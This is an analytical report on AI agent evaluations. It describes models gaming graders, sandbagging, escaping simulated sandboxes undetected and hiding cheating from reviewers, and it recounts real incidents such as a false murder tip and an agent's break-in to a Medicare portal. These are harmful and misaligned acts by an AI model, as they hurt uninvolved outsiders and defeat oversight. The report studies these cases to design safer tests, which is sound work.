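The figure doesn't show that scores for operational skill are wrong, because it comes from a different kind of test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The figure also needs a comparison with real work. If the model suspected a test in 90% of real incidents too, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real incidents. In an earlier experiment by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Fu and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real sessions. This means it would rate a random test as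 more test-like than a random real session 83% of the time.

Recognizing a test also can't give an agent a skill it lacks. An agent that knows Astronomy Shop is a test still has to find out which setting is missing. Recognition could make a score too low if the agent deliberately underperforms, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. It could also prompt the agent to look for the grader or the answers, as on BrowseComp, and so make the score too high. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also describes models searching for grading scripts during tests.

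The finding matters more for tests of restraint, such as whether an agent leaves customers' data alone. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. An agent that respects every limit in Incident-Arena may therefore be less careful in a real company.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. This advice also applies to infrastructure, because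 an agent might delete a production database that it mistakes for a test copy.

It isn't known how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't say how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

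A tester could measure how recognizing a test affects an agent by staging the same fault in the ordinary Astronomy Shop and in a disguised copy with new names and a more believable history. Similar pass rates would suggest that recognition has little effect on skill, and comparing the number of unpermitted changes would show its effect on restraint. Incident-Arena's purpose is meant to be hidden by plain instructions without formatting or the stylistic habits of AI writing, but Fu and colleagues don't report whether this works.

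### Defences and what they miss

The simplest defence is to run each task with an agent that does nothing and confirm that the agent fails. This catches a verifier that passes a broken system or a fault that clears by itself. The tester also applies a known good solution and confirms that it passes, which catches tasks that nobody can complete. Fu and colleagues repeat both runs in every experiment to notice if a task stops working. They compared Incident-Arena with 12 other benchmarks and found none that states both requirements, although some developers may run these checks without reporting them.

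Impossible tasks also seem to encourage gaming. An early version of Incident-Arena left out required submission criteria, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the grader instead of completing the task. The most persistent cheating AISI describes also occurred in a task that a configuration error had made impossible. These are only two cases, but they give testers another reason to try the known solution first.

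One run of each kind is a weak check if the system behaves differently from run to run. If a verifier wrongly passes an idle agent one time in five, a single run would miss the flaw 80% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 11% of the time. Neither kind of run covers the bad repairs in between, such as restarting everything or deleting a queue. Testers could script a few of these and confirm that they fail. Fu and colleagues go further and have other agents try to game each task before release.

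Private tasks keep answers out of training data and search results, at least at first. ITBench-AA has 19 private tasks and 40 public ones, so a much lower score on the private tasks could be a sign of contamination. But if an agent passed about half the tasks, the gap would have to be around 27 points to stand out clearly from chance. Keeping tasks private also makes their errors harder to find. Classmethod could discover the wrong reference answer in aws-bench only because AWS had published the task.

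Varying the environment makes memorised answers less useful and defeats scripts that replay recorded clicks. The change has to affect the solution, though. Renaming the cart service does little if the missing setting is always CART_ADDR, while moving the fault to a different service forces the agent to investigate again.

Restricting the network stops most searches for answers. Incident-Arena's agents can reach only the services that run their models and the sites that supply software packages, because two of its three applications are public. Blocks on individual commands are weaker. MIRI reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Restricting the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and it also blocks access to the manuals an engineer would use. Testers could put a fixed copy of the manuals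 inside the test system.

None of these measures shows how an agent passed, so someone still has to read the transcripts. AISI reviews them by hand before it publishes capability results, but that is hard to do for a benchmark like Incident-Arena, whose 3,000 trials contain about 204,000 steps. Asking the agents can't replace this review, because in AISI's experiments models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

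A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can also miss misbehaviour. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study, describes a test in which models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the test measured escape attempts, it doesn't show how often an agent repairing a cluster would hide a shortcut.

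Testers can plant a decoy, such as a file labelled as the solution that names a plausible but wrong cause, to reduce some of the guesswork about an agent's intentions. If the agent opens the file and then reports that cause, it almost certainly copied the answer. A decoy catches only agents that look where the tester put it, and a model that identifies the task as a possible test may also recognise the decoy.

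## What happens when tests reach systems that belong to others

In 2026, laboratories reviewed transcripts of their own tests and found that some agents had acted on real websites and servers whose owners were not involved in the tests.

Testers have a good reason to allow open internet access: an engineer repairing a cluster looks up error messages, downloads software and checks whether a supplier has an outage, so a test that forbids all this measures a narrower job. But open access also exposes outsiders to the agent's mistakes. Unlike a company that tests an agent on its own database, the owner of a public website hasn't accepted the risk of damage and usually doesn't know that a test is taking place.

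### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

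*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and the paid database to a state agency. Other cases involved websites of US federal and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld most of the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

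Most of the cases were found in a review that began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, which are meant to run without an internet connection. Anthropic then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allow access on purpose so the company can grade Claude on real-world tasks. The reviewers first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins Anthropic had already disclosed. They found none, then searched for milder cases.

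Rijo points out that Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. The four categories could cover four incidents or hundreds, so another tester can't use the report to estimate the risk of a run.

The evidence also comes mainly from evaluations, although the report's title mentions internal use. When the report appeared, Anthropic was still scanning its everyday use of Claude and its models' training environments. Nobody can yet tell from these cases whether agents overstep more often in tests or at work.

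Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions. The new tooling blocked every case in the report, which is a fairly easy test because the designers already knew the cases. Results on actions that nobody has seen before, and the rate at which the tooling blocks legitimate work, would be more informative.

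### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Although it had no information, the model filled in and submitted the form for one of the murders, writing, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

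The model plainly made a bad choice, but so did whoever designed the task, since there is little to do on a tip form except send a tip. Anyone choosing pages at random has to consider the worst page the sample might include, and the web has many forms for reporting crimes, emergencies and child abuse.

The police site's spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives (Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026)). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. The model had sent the message 81 days earlier. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", Fortune reports. Police officials also met company representatives.

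"Minimal impact" is accurate, but only because the police happened to have a good filter. A more detailed message might have got past it and wasted several days of a detective's time. Testers who ignore the harm an incident could easily have done will judge themselves too leniently.

In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reports for the Associated Press on a separate case, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Telling an agent where to stop is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

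### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the fullest account of the OpenAI case. Its timeline draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was running without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

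OpenAI's security team found the incident while looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the agent was not working for a customer, but it isn't clear whether it was being tested or trained. The portal's owner has little reason to care which it was, but people setting rules do, because a rule that covered only evaluations might have missed this case.

The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access.

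The email also clears up a disagreement from September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) observed that OpenAI's published account didn't support this, but OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks earlier.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August, within 54 days of the breach, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later. The government took the remaining nine days to pass the news on. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and senior officials and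 Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it several days later.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

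### When the test is itself an attack

The most serious incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where breaking into systems is the task. In one test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

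Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. That rate can't be applied to an agent that repairs web shops, because nobody tells that agent to attack anything. But the runs do show that realism in the wrong kind of test can seriously harm outsiders.

The four break-ins during Anthropic's own tests had a different cause. The company had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

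Finding all four break-ins took two attempts. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the fourth break-in, which dated from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad. A useful rate of harm would divide the four break-ins by the number of runs that were really online, not by all 481 million transcripts, because an agent with no connection can't harm an outsider.

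OpenAI's agents got through a barrier and reached Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, during a benchmark meant to measure the most that the models could do in a cyberattack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about the incident on 24 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

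Responsibility is easiest to assign when someone chose to connect the test, as AISI did, although Anthropic had supplied a model without its normal safeguards. It is harder to assign when two organisations each assume the other has closed the connection. A contract can specify which of them must check that it is closed.

The check takes little effort. Before each run, a script inside the test environment tries to reach an outside address, and the harness does not start the run if the script succeeds. This would probably have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, though not an escape like OpenAI's. The environment also has to pass this check before testers tell a model that everything around it is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 was already too ready to believe that real people were simulated, and a tester who wrongly tells a model that its surroundings are simulated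 removes one of its reasons for holding back.

### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

Testers can choose among several protections, and most of them make a test less realistic.

| Safeguard | Harm it prevents | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable accounts | Damage to the tester's or customers' own records | Years of accumulated data, settings and permissions |
| Read-only credentials | Changes to systems that the credentials open | Repairs, and any other task that changes something |
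| A list of allowed addresses | Contact with every other site and server | Open-ended searching, and the agent's judgment about which sources to trust |
| Recorded or copied sites | All contact with the real site | Behaviour that the copy's builder didn't foresee |
| Blocking final submissions | False reports, unwanted orders and bookings | The site's reply, including errors the agent would have to correct |
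| Spending limits | Large bills and bulk purchases | Tasks that need expensive resources |
| Human approval | Any harmful step that the reviewer recognises | Speed, and evidence of how the agent behaves alone |

Several of these safeguards mainly protect the tester. An agent in a disposable account, like those in aws-bench, can still send anything to a stranger's website. Read-only credentials limit an agent only where it uses them, so they don't stop it from exploiting a flaw in somebody else's server. Spending limits would have made no difference in Philadelphia, because submitting a tip is free. They wouldn't have protected the state agency's database either, because Claude got the data without paying the fee.

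Blocking the final submission would have stopped the false tip, and the harness would still have recorded the most important finding, that the model tried to send it. But it is hard to know which request is final. Some forms save each answer as the user types it, and on a badly built site an ordinary link can cancel an order. To be safe, the tester could block every request that sends data, but then the agent couldn't log in to many sites or use their search boxes.

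For infrastructure tests, the strongest protection is a list of the addresses the agent may reach. It would have kept OpenAI's agent away from the Medicare portal, and it barely limits the test when the broken system is inside the test and the agent needs only manuals and software packages from outside. Incident-Arena already restricts its agents this way. The network has to enforce the list on every connection, because a tool that checks only the address the agent typed can miss a redirect. For an agent whose job is to research medical spending across the web, the same list would block most of the task.

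Human approval covers the widest range of harm, but the time it takes depends on which actions the reviewer has to see. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks of 30 actions each, and a person needs 10 seconds to judge an action. Reviewing everything would take 83 hours. If only 3.1% of the actions change anything, as with the Kiro team's agent, reviewing those would take about two and a half hours. But that would miss much of what the agent did on the Medicare portal, which was reading. The reviewer would therefore also have to approve the first contact with each new site, and probably any attempt to get past a refusal.

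*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic has automated part of this review with a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions as they happen. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves the run unfinished, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to count that as a failure. It probably should count if the agent really was trying to escape.

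### Rules and notification

The laboratories and institutes have so far made most of their rules after something went wrong. Anthropic suspended live access and AISI changed its default, but these decisions apply only to their own tests. The law is also unsettled. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system accesses data without authorisation or human direction.

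Computer scientists can borrow from an older ethical standard, the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It asks researchers who study networks and computer systems to identify everyone their work could affect, including people who never agreed to take part, and to reduce the harm to them. A tester who had done this for "randomly selected webpages" would have had a fair chance of anticipating that one might contain a police form.

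Evaluators need separate rules for notifying the owners of affected systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would help in cases like the wiki, where employees had reportedly known for weeks. It would have helped less with the Medicare breach, where the largest part of the delay came before OpenAI had documented anything. A better rule would also limit the time to discovery. For example, a tester could scan every run with live access within a day of its end, and start no new runs until the scan is finished. The tester would then contact the security staff of any affected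 organisation directly and confirm that someone had read the message.

### How much live access a test may have

Measuring how much open access changes the results would help narrow this dispute. Agents could attempt the same SREGym faults with a short list of allowed addresses and with the open internet, under close monitoring. If they repaired about as many systems either way and ranked in the same order, there would be no case for open access in tests of this kind.

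To study how often agents harm outsiders without harming any real ones, testers could build an imitation of the web with tip forms, paid databases and poorly protected portals, give agents ordinary work to do there, and count the unwanted actions. If an agent takes none in n independent runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

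This requires many clean runs. After 3,000 of them, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so a laboratory that then carried out 100,000 live runs might harm outsiders 100 times. To expect no more than one such incident, it would first need about 300,000 clean runs. Even those runs could understate the risk if the agents recognised the imitation and behaved better in it than they would on live systems.

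Testers could check for this on real websites whose owners have agreed to take part, much as companies already invite outsiders to look for security flaws. The owners would know that agents might arrive in the next few months, without knowing exactly when, and would report anything that went wrong. These sites wouldn't be typical, since a hospital is less likely to volunteer than a software company. But they are live, and any mistake would affect someone who had accepted the risk.

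Testers can't determine by measurement how much harm is acceptable, and they shouldn't be the only ones to decide. The answer will also differ by site. The owner of a recipe website may not mind a few hundred extra page views, but the Philadelphia police would presumably not want any false tips. Testers can respect that by leaving such forms out of live tests.
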